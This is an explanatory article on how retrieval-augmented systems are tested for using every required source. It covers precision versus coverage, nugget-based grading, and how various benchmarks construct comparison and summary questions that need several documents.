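# Testing whether retrieval-augmented systems use every source: comparison questions, long-form answers and how they are graded

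## Retrieval-augmented systems and questions that need several sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and a language model uses them to write an answer to a question. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues call RAG the default way to get a model to answer from text outside its training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

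A retrieval-augmented system can give an answer that is correct in every sentence but leaves out a whole source. For example, if a user asks how two drugs and a placebo performed, the system may find only the reports on one drug and the placebo, and compare those two accurately, with citations. A reader who has never seen the report on the other drug is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

This mostly affects comparison questions, which compare facts from two or more sources, and summary questions, which ask for a long answer covering several aspects of a subject. Both have *required sources*, the documents needed for a complete answer. An answer that uses only some of them is a *partial-source answer*.

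### From a question to an answer

A RAG system searches a body of documents called its collection, which can be one company's policy folder or a large part of the web. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 2026 RAG track used a collection of about 553 million documents, according to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026).

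Most documents are too long to search as single units, so system builders cut them into passages (also called "chunks" or "segments"). Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) that the passages in the 2025 TREC collection come from a window slid along each full document. A fixed-length cut can split an explanation in two, and a system can then retrieve one half without the other.

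The retriever searches for passages by scoring how well each one matches the question. Some methods, of which BM25 is the best known, match exact words. Others, including the one Lewis and colleagues used, run the question and the passage through neural networks that turn each into a vector (a list of numbers), then take the inner product of the two vectors as the score. Word matching handles rare names well but paraphrase badly, while vectors handle paraphrase better, so many systems run both and merge the rankings.

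The *k* highest-scoring passages form the top-k list. In a simple system, the model that writes the answer receives only these passages from the collection. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with *k* at 5 or 10, and the TREC organisers asked for lists of 100.

A vector search returns its best *k* passages for any question, even if the answer is nowhere in the collection. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold a page. The usual scoring also rates each passage on its own, so it does not check whether the passages together cover the question. Five near-copies of one relevant page can fill a list of five, although four of them are redundant. For this reason, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, argue that a retriever feeding a long answer should look for documents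 that jointly cover the different aspects of the answer.

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary vector retriever on questions that each need two to four facts from different news articles. The top 10 results included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. The researchers did not try rewriting the questions or adding word matching, either of which might raise the 19%, though one weak setting is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

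The last component is the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Designers normally paste the top-k passages into its prompt along with the question. Lewis and colleagues instead built two versions. One computed the probability of the entire answer from each passage separately, then combined the probabilities across passages. The other could draw on a different passage for each token (a word or part of a word). The token-by-token version was better at writing *Jeopardy!* questions. Lewis and colleagues suggested that this was because such questions often contain two separate pieces of information, which may come from two documents.

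A present-day generator reads all *k* passages at once, so it can combine them, but it does not have to. It can also draw on a good deal of knowledge from training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries, the 2020 system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the documents.

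Many newer systems are *agentic*, meaning the model decides as it works whether to search again and what to search for. This gives the system another chance to find a source it missed, if the model detects that information is missing.

### Precision, coverage and nuggets

There are two separate things to ask about the facts in an answer. Is what it states right? And does it state what it should? Precision measures the correctness of what is there, and coverage (which specialists in retrieval call recall) measures completeness:

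$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{claims in the answer that the evidence supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{needed facts that the answer states}}{\text{all needed facts}}$$

Precision is much easier to check than coverage because the two have different denominators. Precision divides by the number of claims in the answer, and anyone with the answer and the evidence can count those claims and look them up. Coverage divides by the number of facts the answer should contain, and a list of those facts can't be drawn from the answer because some of them may be missing from it.

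The lists used to grade long answers are usually made up of nuggets. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* defines a nugget as a fact that an assessor can judge to be either present in a response or missing from it. Some nuggets are *vital*, meaning that a good answer must include them. For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: that he was an actor, his accident, and his treatment. One system mentioned the acting and the accident but not the treatment, so it scored two out of three on the vital nuggets.

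Coverage alone is a bad target because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire collection. Voorhees also saw this problem and penalised length. The 2025 TREC track instead capped answers at 400 words.

More than twenty years later, the method is back in use for RAG. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) have language models draft the nuggets, and they compare the finished list to an answer key. TREC separately grades *support*, which is whether a cited passage backs the sentence that cites it, so an answer can get full marks for support even if it omits half of what the question asked for.

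Long texts written by language models often score higher on precision than on coverage, but not always. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, had six models write long texts without retrieval and scored both. On biographies, and on a mixed set of prompts built from web pages, all six scored higher on precision, sometimes by a wide margin. GPT-4o-mini, for example, got 33.4% precision and 7.2% coverage on the web-page prompts. On a third set, of broad factual questions, three of the six scored higher on coverage. The models tested are not recent.

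Retrieval-augmented systems still had plenty of room to improve in 2026, though. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) gives the official scores for 25 long requests, graded with nuggets that people wrote by hand. Vital nuggets are the facts that an answer must contain, and *strict vital recall* is the share of them that an answer states in full. The median was 0.488 and the best score was 0.729, so a middling system omitted or only partly stated about half of the vital nuggets. These scores do not show whether the missing facts came from documents that a system never used or from documents that it used carelessly.

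### Three parental leave policies

An example with invented firms and figures illustrates the difference. The question is *How do the parental leave policies of Alder, Birch and Cedar compare in length and pay?* The collection holds one document per firm, each a single passage.

| Document | Length of leave | Pay | Worth in weeks of full pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Alder) | 16 weeks | full pay | 16 × 1.0 = 16 |
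| B (Birch) | 12 weeks | 60% pay | 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 |
| C (Cedar) | 20 weeks | first 10 weeks at full pay, the rest unpaid | 10 × 1.0 + 10 × 0 = 10 |

A complete answer has seven nuggets. Six are the length and the pay terms from each of the three documents. The seventh is the conclusion that Alder pays the most, the equivalent of 16 weeks at full pay, compared with 10 at Cedar and 7.2 at Birch. No document contains that conclusion, and reaching it requires all three.

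Whether a question needs several sources depends on the collection as much as on the question. *Measuring Retrieval Complexity in Question Answering Systems* (Gabburo, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) compares "Are lions bigger than tigers?" with "Are lions bigger than freezers?" The questions have the same form, but people often write about lions and tigers together, so a single page may well answer the first. A page that compares lions with freezers probably doesn't exist. Similarly, the question about Alder, Birch and Cedar would need only one source if a magazine had printed a table of all three leave policies, but in the example no such table exists.

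Now suppose that a system answers as follows, citing document A for the first sentence, C for the next, and both for the last:

> Alder gives 16 weeks of parental leave at full pay. Cedar gives 20 weeks, the first 10 at full pay and the rest unpaid. Alder therefore pays more than Cedar.

This partial-source answer makes five claims (four facts and one comparison), and documents A and C support all five, so its precision is 5/5. Its coverage is 4/7, or about 57%. The comparison does not match the seventh nugget, which ranks three firms, because the answer ranks only two and never mentions Birch.

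Those three sentences lead a reader to the right firm only by luck. A lenient grader might accept them, because a reader asked only which firm pays most would correctly say Alder. But if document B had promised 18 weeks at full pay, a system that never used B would have written the same three sentences. All three would still be true, but the reader would name the wrong firm.

### One text, two causes

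With *k* set to 3, two runs of the system can produce identical output, including the citations, for different reasons. In one run, the retriever returns A, C and a news item about Cedar's leave, so the generator writes its answer without any information about Birch. In the other, the retriever returns the three correct passages, A, B and C, but the generator uses only A and C.

When a generator has received nothing about Birch, its answer sometimes mentions the gap, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, then gave them questions with insufficient evidence. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of them. The largest of the 12 had 32 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may behave better. Even so, a reader can't tell from an answer that omits Birch whether the generator received Birch's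 policy.

The generator also causes some of the errors. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), a study of small local models answering questions about scientific documents, includes cases in which the model received the right figure or table but gave only one of the correct values the question asked for. *VELD-QA* (2026), which tests questions about long documents with charts and other visual evidence, found that the main source of error depended on the model. When the retriever missed a needed page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 35 to 39 points below their level with the correct pages supplied. When it found every needed page, they scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points below that level. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even with every needed page in its context. Most of its errors were wrong values read from the right page, so it misread the source rather than omitting it.

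Scoring only the final answer mixes these causes together, as Banerjee and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both complain. For agentic systems, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, further divide missed passages into those that no query could have retrieved and those that the agent never searched for. They note that the search log looks the same in both cases.

The finished answer alone therefore cannot show whether a system uses all its sources, and a tester needs evidence on three questions. The first is whether the question needed every source, which for the leave policies means whether a reader could have found all seven nuggets without document B. The second is whether the answer used every source. Here it plainly did not, but a longer answer might mention Birch in passing, or cite B for a sentence that doesn't draw on it. The third is whether the system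 lost the missing source in the search or in the writing, since a better retriever would fix only the run in which B was not retrieved.

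## Writing comparison questions that need every source

Some comparison questions about the leave policies of three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, barely test whether a system used all three documents. If the question is which firm pays the most, a system that never used Birch's policy will still answer "Alder" and score full marks. If the question is how many weeks of leave the three firms give in total, the same system will give the wrong number.

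### Forms of comparison question

This table puts five questions to the three policies. The last column shows what a careful reader would answer without Birch's document.

| Form | Question | Complete answer | Answer without Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is largest | Which firm's leave is worth the most weeks of full pay? | Alder | Alder |
| Side-by-side table | What are the length and pay terms at each firm? | Three rows | Two rows |
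| Agreement | Do all three firms give full pay for the whole leave? | No | No |
| Count | How many of the three firms give at least 15 weeks? | Two | Two |
| Total | How many weeks do the three firms give between them? | 48 | 36 |

The missing document affects only the side-by-side table and the total. The agreement question is weak because one policy that cuts pay is enough to answer it, and Cedar's does. The count is still correct because Birch gives 12 weeks, which is below the threshold. With a threshold of 10 weeks, the complete answer would be three, and the count would be wrong without Birch's policy. A document affects a count only if it meets the condition, so the designer has to check each one.

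Questions about change over time need several documents on the same subject. Suppose Birch gave 8 weeks of leave in 2022, raised it to 14 in 2024 and later cut it to the current 12, with one policy document for each version. "Is Birch's leave longer than it was in 2022?" needs only the oldest and newest documents. "How has Birch's leave changed since 2022?" needs all three, because a reader without the 2024 policy would report a rise from 8 to 12 weeks and miss the cut.

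Omissions are easier to notice when the question names the things to compare. "Compare Alder, Birch and Cedar" gives the system three names to search for, and a reader can see if the answer leaves one out. "Which firms in the collection give at least 15 weeks?" gives no names, so neither the system nor its user can tell from the firms found so far whether there are more.

### Why "which is best" is a weak test

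The "which is largest" form is probably the most natural comparison question, and the chance of answering it correctly from incomplete evidence is easy to work out. Suppose that *k* documents each describe one option and that one option is the best. (Here *k* counts the options, not the passages in a top-k list.) A reader sees *m* of the documents, picked at random, and names the best option among them. The reader is right exactly when the winner's document is one of the *m*. There are $\binom{k}{m}$ ways to pick the documents, and $\binom{k-1}{m-1}$ of them include the winner's, so

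$$P(\text{right})=\binom{k-1}{m-1}\Big/\binom{k}{m}=\frac{m}{k}$$

In the leave example, *k* is 3, and a reader who misses one document has *m* = 2. A reader who sees Alder and Birch, or Alder and Cedar, correctly answers "Alder". A reader who sees Birch and Cedar wrongly answers "Cedar". Two of the three pairs therefore give the right answer, which matches the formula.

Under this formula, adding documents may not make a test harder. With ten options, a system that always drops one document still gets 90% of the questions right. Real omissions also aren't random. A retriever probably finds well-documented firms more easily than obscure ones, and if the well-documented firms also tend to have the best policies, the chance of a lucky answer is higher than *m/k*.

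The same arithmetic applies to agreement questions when exactly one of the *k* documents disagrees with the rest. A reader who sees *m* of them, where *m* is at least two, notices the conflict only if the one that disagrees is included, which has probability *m/k*. When all the documents agree, a reader who has seen only some of them will always correctly say that they agree.

If the grader requires every row, a reader missing any document fails a question that asks for a side-by-side table. If the grader gives partial credit, a reader with *m* of the *k* documents earns *m/k* of the marks, the same as the average score on "which is best". But the table's missing rows show which documents the reader lacked, while a correct answer of "Alder" doesn't show that any were missing.

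If a question asks for a total, missing a document makes the answer wrong unless that document's figure is zero. The wrong total can also show which document was missed. The three leave lengths are 16, 12 and 20 weeks, so leaving one out gives 28, 36 or 32. These sums all differ, so an answer of 36 suggests that the system missed Birch's 12 weeks. A designer can't choose the figures in real documents but can check whether their partial sums are distinct.

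A system can use every document and still get a total wrong. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro every Wikipedia article needed to answer their questions, and it still got about 27% of the questions wrong. About 80% of those errors were on questions that involved numbers, tables or a final step such as converting a year to Roman numerals. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but a wrong total could still mean either that the system missed a document or that it added wrongly.

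The safest design is to ask for the value from each source as well as the conclusion, which is why the leave question has seven nuggets. If the answer has to be short, asking for a ratio or a difference is better than asking for the winner. One question in the Krishna set is how many times faster the second-fastest bird in the Americas is than the fastest human. If the question were only which is faster, a system could easily guess the bird, but it needs both speeds to work out the ratio.

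### Questions that people write

The most direct way to get questions of this kind is to pay people to write them. Krishna and colleagues first tried a cheaper method, giving a language model several Wikipedia articles and telling it to write questions that combined information from all of them. More than 30% of the questions and answers contained invented material, and the model struggled to write any that strictly needed more than four articles. After removing the invented material by hand, the researchers put the remaining questions to the same model, which answered about 32% of them correctly. The instructions had produced hard questions but not reliable ones, so the team gave the core instructions to human annotators instead.

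Annotators wrote the 824 trivia-style questions in FRAMES, each with a single answer, and listed the Wikipedia articles needed to reach it. About 36% of the questions need two articles, 35% need three and 16% need four, with a maximum of 15. Three months later, they checked the answers again and dropped the 5.5% of questions whose answers were no longer true. They also added dates to questions whose answers could change, and removed all yes-or-no questions because a system would get half of them right by guessing.

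That last rule reduces blind guessing, but it does less against systems that read only some of the sources. A question about which of two people won more medals would pass the rule because its answer is a name, but a system that has information about only one of them would still be right about half the time.

*MoNaCo* (Wolfson, 2025) targets questions that need far more sources. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote questions without templates that would interest a particular kind of person. The 1,315 questions have an average of 43.3 supporting documents each, with a median of 12. A "document" here is a single sentence, table or list from Wikipedia, not a whole page.

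One of the questions is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. Answering it properly means looking up the politics and leader of every party in every country, which takes the equivalent of 719 Wikipedia pages. But the final answer is yes or no, and a reader who checked only half of the countries might well reach the same one. The set makes up for this by including the full chain of steps for each question: the smaller questions, their answers and evidence, and operations such as filtering and counting. This lets a tester grade the steps as well as the final answer.

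The accompanying paper, *MoNaCo* (2025), reports that its questions average 14.5 words, compared with 17.5 in HotpotQA, an older Wikipedia set whose questions mostly join two passages. Question length therefore appears to be a poor guide to how many sources a question needs.

Wolfson reports scores as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is high only when both are high. The 15 models tested were the leading ones of mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 61.2% and a perfect answer on 38.7% of questions.

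### Questions built from extracted facts

Writing these questions by hand is slow and expensive, so many designers first extract facts from the documents and then build questions from those facts. Tang and Yang (2024) did this with news articles in *MultiHop-RAG*. They kept pieces of evidence whose keywords overlapped with evidence in other articles, and had GPT-4 restate each piece as a short claim. They then looked for a "bridge", meaning a person, company or topic that the claims shared, and had GPT-4 write a question connecting the claims through it.

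The result is 2,556 questions of four types. An inference question asks the system to identify something from facts in several articles. A comparison question compares claims in different articles, and a temporal question depends on the order of events. A null question has no answer in the collection, and the right response is to say that. One temporal question asks whether Engadget reported a discount on a certain MacBook before The Verge reported one on a pair of Samsung earbuds. A system needs both articles to be sure of the order, but it has an even chance of guessing correctly. The shared bridge makes it likely that the articles are related, but it doesn't guarantee that the question needs all of them.

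A more systematic version is to put the same questions to every document, collect the answers in a table, and write comparison questions from the table. Sveistrys and Kunert (2025), in *PluriHop*, did this with 191 technical reports on wind turbines, including oil analyses, inspections and service records. They wrote two to seven questions for each kind of report, such as the iron concentration in an oil sample, and checked the answers by hand. They then gave the table of answers to a language model and told it to write questions that

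- need many of the single answers,
- would be useful to a wind-turbine technician,
- require a search through all the documents, and
- leave a good deal of similar but irrelevant material in the collection. If the reports run from 2018 to 2022, for example, the question should cover only 2020 to 2022.

After another manual check, they had 48 questions.

With this method, the designer knows what every document contributes, and anyone with the full table can delete a row to see whether the answer changes. Getting this information takes extra work with the human-written sets or the bridge method.

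### Questions where every document counts

Sveistrys and Kunert also tried to define the kind of question that they were after, which they call "pluri-hop". It has to meet three conditions:

1. Recall sensitivity: if the system misses even one relevant passage, the answer is wrong.
2. Exhaustiveness: the passages found so far never reveal whether the set is complete, so in principle the system must check every document.
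3. Exactness: there is one best answer, and any other is incomplete or contains something superfluous or wrong.

These conditions are useful, but a question can meet some of them without meeting all. One of their examples asks for the highest and lowest haemoglobin values among all of a patient's blood tests. It is exhaustive, because any unread test might hold a new extreme, but it isn't very sensitive to a missing document. If the patient had 20 tests and the system misses one at random, the answer changes only in the 2 cases out of 20 where the missing test held the highest or lowest value. The question meets the first condition only if "relevant" means just those two tests, and nobody can identify them without reading all 20. Another of their examples asks which turbines had serious blade damage in a given year and when someone first noted it. This question is more sensitive, because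 a missing report can remove a turbine from the list or change a date.

They graded answers by splitting them into statements and comparing these with the statements in a reference answer. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the generator, none of the existing systems had an F1 above 40%. Their own method reached 47%. It breaks the question into smaller ones and asks them of each document that passes a relevance filter that takes little compute. The low scores follow a familiar pattern of accurate but incomplete answers. A simple pipeline with GPT-4o had a precision of 0.81 and a recall (coverage) of 0.10, so most of what it wrote was right, but it left out almost everything it should have included. The generators date from 2024 and 2025. The test has only 48 questions, so a few lucky answers can move a score by several points.

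*Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had a similar aim. Its benchmark, Loong, has 1,600 test cases with an average of 11 documents each, drawn from financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. The model receives all the documents at once, so retrieval can't cause its errors. For the financial reports, the team picked hundreds of attributes by hand, used GPT-4o to extract their values from every report, and built questions from those values, partly with templates and partly with GPT-4o.

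The paper's central claim is that ignoring any document will make the answer fail. This is plainly not meant for the 250 "spotlight" questions, where one document holds the answer and the others are noise. But the *m/k* arithmetic shows that it doesn't hold for many of the comparison questions either. There are 300 of those, in three kinds:

- 87 ask for all the values of some attribute in order,
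- 143 ask for the largest or smallest value, and
- 70 ask for everything that falls within a given range.

Only the first kind needs every document. On the 143 questions about extremes, a model that skips one of 11 documents at random will still be right about 91% of the time. On the range questions, skipping a document that falls outside the range doesn't change the answer.

Even so, the models of 2024 did much worse on questions with scattered evidence. GPT-4o averaged 74 out of 100 on spotlight questions, 51 on comparison and 44 on clustering, where the model sorts the documents into groups. It got a perfect score on 62% of the spotlight questions but only 9% of the clustering ones. Part of the gap may come from the test procedure, because the researchers left out documents that didn't fit within a model's input limit. GPT-4o's limit was 128,000 tokens and some cases ran to 250,000, so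 it couldn't use every source in the longest cases. But in cases of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, where GPT-4o saw every document, it still averaged 86 on spotlight questions and only 64 on comparison.

### Starting from one document and finding its partner

In a large, mixed collection, a designer can't put the same question to every document. A common alternative is to start with one document and look for a second that completes it. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *LiveRAG*, built the questions for a 2025 competition in this way, using a large sample of web pages as the collection. For a comparison question, their tool works as follows:

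1. It draws a document at random from a pool that a language model has already screened for qualities such as factual content and credibility.
2. A language model writes three questions that this document can only partly answer, and for each one a search query for the missing information.
3. A search returns five documents for each query.
4. The model picks the document that best complements the first. The prompt tells it that a question must be answerable from the two documents together, and that the information needed from each must be absent from the other. It gives a short reason and then its choice, or "null" if no candidate is suitable.
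5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the question and the reference answer from the pair.

The fourth step is meant to make the question need two sources. Of the 895 questions in the set, 137 came from two documents, either as comparisons or as "multi-aspect" questions about two sides of one subject. These were harder for the competing systems than questions from one document. They averaged 0.09 on a difficulty scale that the team fitted to the competitors' scores, where higher means harder, while questions from one document averaged −1.08.

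One of the prompt's example comparison questions is "Who is older, Glenn Hughes or Ross Lynch?", which is the weak form with *k* = 2. Each document must lack the other's facts, so a system with only one of them can't be certain of the answer, but it would still be right at least half the time. The procedure can also produce strained pairings. One question asks how the Portuguese singer Amália Rodrigues and the American singer Gene Chandler both showed good artistic intuition in their choice of musical direction. Answering it requires both documents, but people are unlikely to ask it.

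TRIAD, the system in Brehme and Jatowt's *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), also starts from one document, but it searches the collection for others that resemble it. A language model then looks for a topic that connects them. If there is none, the system tries other starting points. Once it has a topic, a model writes a question of a chosen type. The types include comparisons and "intersection" questions, such as which actor appeared in two particular films.

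TRIAD tests each question before accepting it. An LLM judge decides, among other things, whether the question needs all its documents. A second check takes the documents one at a time and rejects the question if any single one is enough to answer it. A rejected question goes back to the generator with feedback for one more attempt. The single-document check rejected 97 of 703 questions on one collection and 74 of 723 on the other. People then examined 200 of the accepted questions and found that 91% from the first collection and 85% from the second needed several documents, so about one in eight of those examined needed only one. The single-document check also can't catch a three-source question that two sources would answer, so only the LLM judge can reject it.

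A third way to group documents is to cluster them. In *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues built FinDoc-RAG, a set of more than 600 questions at nine levels, using 46 documents from the bank UBS. For the upper levels, they summarised the documents, grouped similar summaries, and had a language model write questions from each group. Each top-level question must rest on one quotation from every document in its group. This rule ensures that the model drew on every document when writing the question, but not that answering the question requires every document.

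The paper's abstract gives the leading systems an accuracy of 0.91 on extracting single facts and 0.44 on synthesis across documents. The drop is real, but the data support it less firmly than those two figures suggest. In the detailed results, the best score at any extraction level is 0.84, and the conclusion gives 0.84 and an average of 0.31. The three cross-document levels have only 4, 24 and 21 questions. All four systems scored highest of all nine levels on the one with 4 questions, and one system got every question there right. The best scores on the other two cross-document levels were 0.49 and 0.48. Every system used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as its generator, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do with the same documents.

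### Model memory and invented collections

Models can answer some questions based on Wikipedia without being given the articles, however carefully the questions are worded, because they were trained on Wikipedia. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of Krishna and colleagues' questions correctly without any documents and 72.9% with every needed article in the prompt. On the questions Wolfson describes, models scored an F1 of 58.7% with all the evidence and about ten points less with none. When given ordinary keyword search results instead, they did worse than with no documents.

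Sveistrys and Kunert argue that scores on Wikipedia-based question sets don't separate information the system retrieved from information its model learned in training. This is one reason to prefer private material, such as the wind-turbine reports they used.

Another solution is to invent the documents. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) created a fictional technology company with about 500,000 documents, including chat messages, emails, support tickets and meeting transcripts. They began with a company overview, a list of major projects, a staff directory, a folder structure and notes on what each folder should contain. Language models wrote the documents from these, so that messages and tickets about the same project refer to the same people and decisions.

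Because the team controls the documents, it can write questions that need several sources. For "completeness" questions, a model wrote documents in groups of 4 to 10, with each group's documents visible together, and deliberately spread the facts among them. For questions about conflicting information, a model rewrote an existing document with certain facts changed, so the designer can ask whether the sources agree and already know where they don't. A real collection may contain such conflicts, but someone has to find them before writing questions about them.

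The completeness questions were the hardest of the ten categories. GPT-5.4, which isn't OpenAI's newest model, answered 40% of them correctly with keyword search, 40% with vector search and 35% when a model explored the folders with command-line tools for up to ten minutes. There were only 20 of these questions, too few to establish much, and the gap between 40% and 35% is a single question. Exploring the folders found 59% of the required documents, compared with 46.5% for keyword search and 33.4% for vector search, but in this test finding more of the sources didn't lead to more correct answers. The conflicting-information questions were much easier, with 60% to 90% answered correctly.

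The models that invented the documents tended to use suspiciously neat numbers and to call companies some variant of "ACME", and their chat threads stayed on topic far more than real ones do. Such a collection might be easier or harder to search than a real one, and Sun and colleagues think the unnatural focus makes it easier in some ways and harder in others.

### What a list of required sources can establish

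These sets are valuable mainly because each one lists the documents behind every question. A tester can use the list to check whether the retriever found those documents and whether the answer contains something from each. But the list only records where the question came from, so another document in the collection might do just as well.

Carmel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own set. Each reference answer comes from one or two documents, but other pages in the collection may hold a better answer or contradict the reference, so a grader may mark a good answer wrong. Their selection prompt compares the two chosen documents only with each other, so it would miss a third page that covers both subjects.

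Sun and colleagues checked their lists of required documents more carefully than most. They ran three different search methods on every question and pooled the results with the original list. A panel of three LLM judges then labelled each document as required, relevant but unnecessary, or unhelpful. The team discarded any question whose list the panel changed. This makes the lists more reliable, but the check can catch an overlooked document only if at least one of the three searches finds it. The team treats the lists as provisional and will revise them as other people's systems find more documents.

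Scores also depend on how the designer found the documents. Brehme and Jatowt tested the same retriever on their generated questions and on human-written questions about the same collections. On one collection, it found 91% of the listed documents for the generated questions, against 19% for the human-written HotpotQA questions. On the other collection, the figures were 93% and 54%. They suspect that the first step of their method caused the gap, because a similarity search can easily find documents that a similarity search has already grouped together. A company that tested its system only on generated questions could greatly overestimate how often the system finds every source.

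The ranking of systems was more stable than their scores. The weakest embedding model, which turns text into vectors, came last by a wide margin on both the generated and the human-written questions. A constructed question set is therefore a reasonable way to choose between two retrievers, but it gives a poor estimate of how often real users will get partial-source answers. That also depends on which questions people ask, and Carmel and colleagues warn that their synthetic questions don't directly reflect the needs of real users.

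## Writing summary and report questions

Comparison questions usually name the things to compare, so a missing row or a wrong total can reveal an omission. A request for a summary or report has no such check, so designers have to list what a complete answer covers. They take that list from the wording of the question, the documents, or a summary that a person has already written.

### Narratives built from search queries

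Search researchers faced this problem long before RAG. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes how TREC's web track of 2009 to 2011 took topics from a search engine's logs and gave each one a list of subtopics. For "adobe indian houses", the subtopics included where the houses came from and how people built them. For "east ridge high school", each subtopic was a different school of that name. A good list of results covered many subtopics without repetition.

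For the 2025 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues wanted longer questions, closer to what people ask a research assistant. They had no ready supply of these and thought writing them by hand was too cumbersome, so they automated it. Their process turned each cluster of related queries into a *narrative*, a request of two or three sentences. One cluster included "Are professional athletes overpaid?" and "How does professional sports influence culture?" In the resulting narrative, a user asks how sport affects society, especially through pay, inclusion, culture and business. The user also asks how changes in equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of each sport.

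The track had 105 narratives. To fix what an answer to each should cover, the team split it into *sub-narratives*:

1. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, read the narrative and its original queries and listed at most ten short sub-queries that overlapped as little as possible. It marked each one as vital or okay (useful but not essential).
2. GPT-4.1 rewrote the list to remove the remaining overlap.
3. Human annotators reviewed every list and edited it where necessary.

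The sport narrative has nine sub-narratives: society in general, pay, inclusion, business, culture, equipment, training, mindset, and the effect of equipment on a sport's popularity. These are only headings, and an answer could cover pay in many ways, so the graders also need specific facts, called nuggets. The nuggets come from documents judged to be at least loosely related to the narrative, and each one goes under a heading. If a nugget fits none of the headings, the graders create a new heading, so the list isn't completely fixed before the systems answer.

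The headings are still a useful outline of a complete answer. NIST, which runs TREC, offers a version of the topics with all the sub-narratives on its data page, *2025 RAG Search Track* (2025), and warns against using it as test data. The nine headings would show a system what to look for before it searched.

This method takes little work and produces aspects that match the question. But no one looks at the documents while writing the narrative or the headings, so the collection might have nothing on one heading, or a single web page might cover all nine.

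### Report requests that people write

In RAGTIME, another TREC track, people write the requests and check them against a collection of about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request states who is asking, what they want and how long the report may be. In an example from *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), an archaeologist leading an expedition wants a report on theories about how and why the Incas built Machu Picchu. Eleven of the 50 problem statements appear twice with different backgrounds, because what a report should contain depends partly on its reader.

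The assessors worked in pairs, and each searched in two languages, reading at most 30 documents in each. A finished request needed a total of ten documents with useful facts, and vital facts in at least two languages. This guarantees that the collection contains information on the subject, which the automated narratives don't guarantee.

The assessors wrote the nuggets after the systems had submitted their reports. They read documents that the systems had cited or retrieved and noted the useful facts. Then they decided which questions a good report would answer for this particular reader, and wrote an average of 16 nuggets per request, each a question paired with its answers. In an earlier dry run, the organisers had language models make nuggets from passages that assessors highlighted, and the average was 146. The short reports were limited to 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, which is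 far too short for 146 facts, so defining a complete report is mostly a matter of deciding what it can leave out.

### Working backwards from a summary

Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, start from a finished answer. Their framework, CRUX, uses two older collections in which people had summarised groups of news stories. One is Multi-News. The other is DUC-2004, from the Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluations for summarising systems. CRUX treats the human summary as the ideal long answer, and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, works backwards from it. The model

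- writes a report request of about 50 words that the summary would satisfy,
- writes sub-questions from the summary, 15 for DUC and 10 for the shorter Multi-News summaries,
- breaks the original news stories into short passages that make sense alone, and
- rates how well each passage answers each sub-question, on a scale from 0 to 5.

A passage counts as answering a sub-question if its rating is at least 3, the *answerability threshold*. This is fairly lenient, because the instructions describe a 3 as a partial answer with noticeable gaps or inaccuracies. The team also tried a threshold of 5, but kept 3 because ranking retrieval methods by the coverage of their passages then agreed better with ranking them by the coverage of the resulting answers (a rank correlation of 0.68, against 0.56).

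The retrieval coverage of a set of passages *Z* is then the share of sub-questions that at least one passage in it answers:

$$\text{coverage}(Z)=\frac{\#\{q\in Q:\ \max_{p\in Z}\, g(p,q)\ge 3\}}{|Q|}$$

Here *g(p, q)* is the rating of passage *p* on sub-question *q*, and *Q* contains only the sub-questions that the original stories can answer. CRUX drops the others, partly because the model may have invented them.

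Because this formula takes the maximum, each sub-question needs a single passage that answers it in full. In the leave example, no single policy shows which of the three firms pays the most, so CRUX would either drop the sub-question that asks this or, given the lenient threshold, accept one firm's policy as a partial answer. A CRUX request may need several passages because its sub-questions are answered in different places, but no sub-question tests whether a system can combine two passages.

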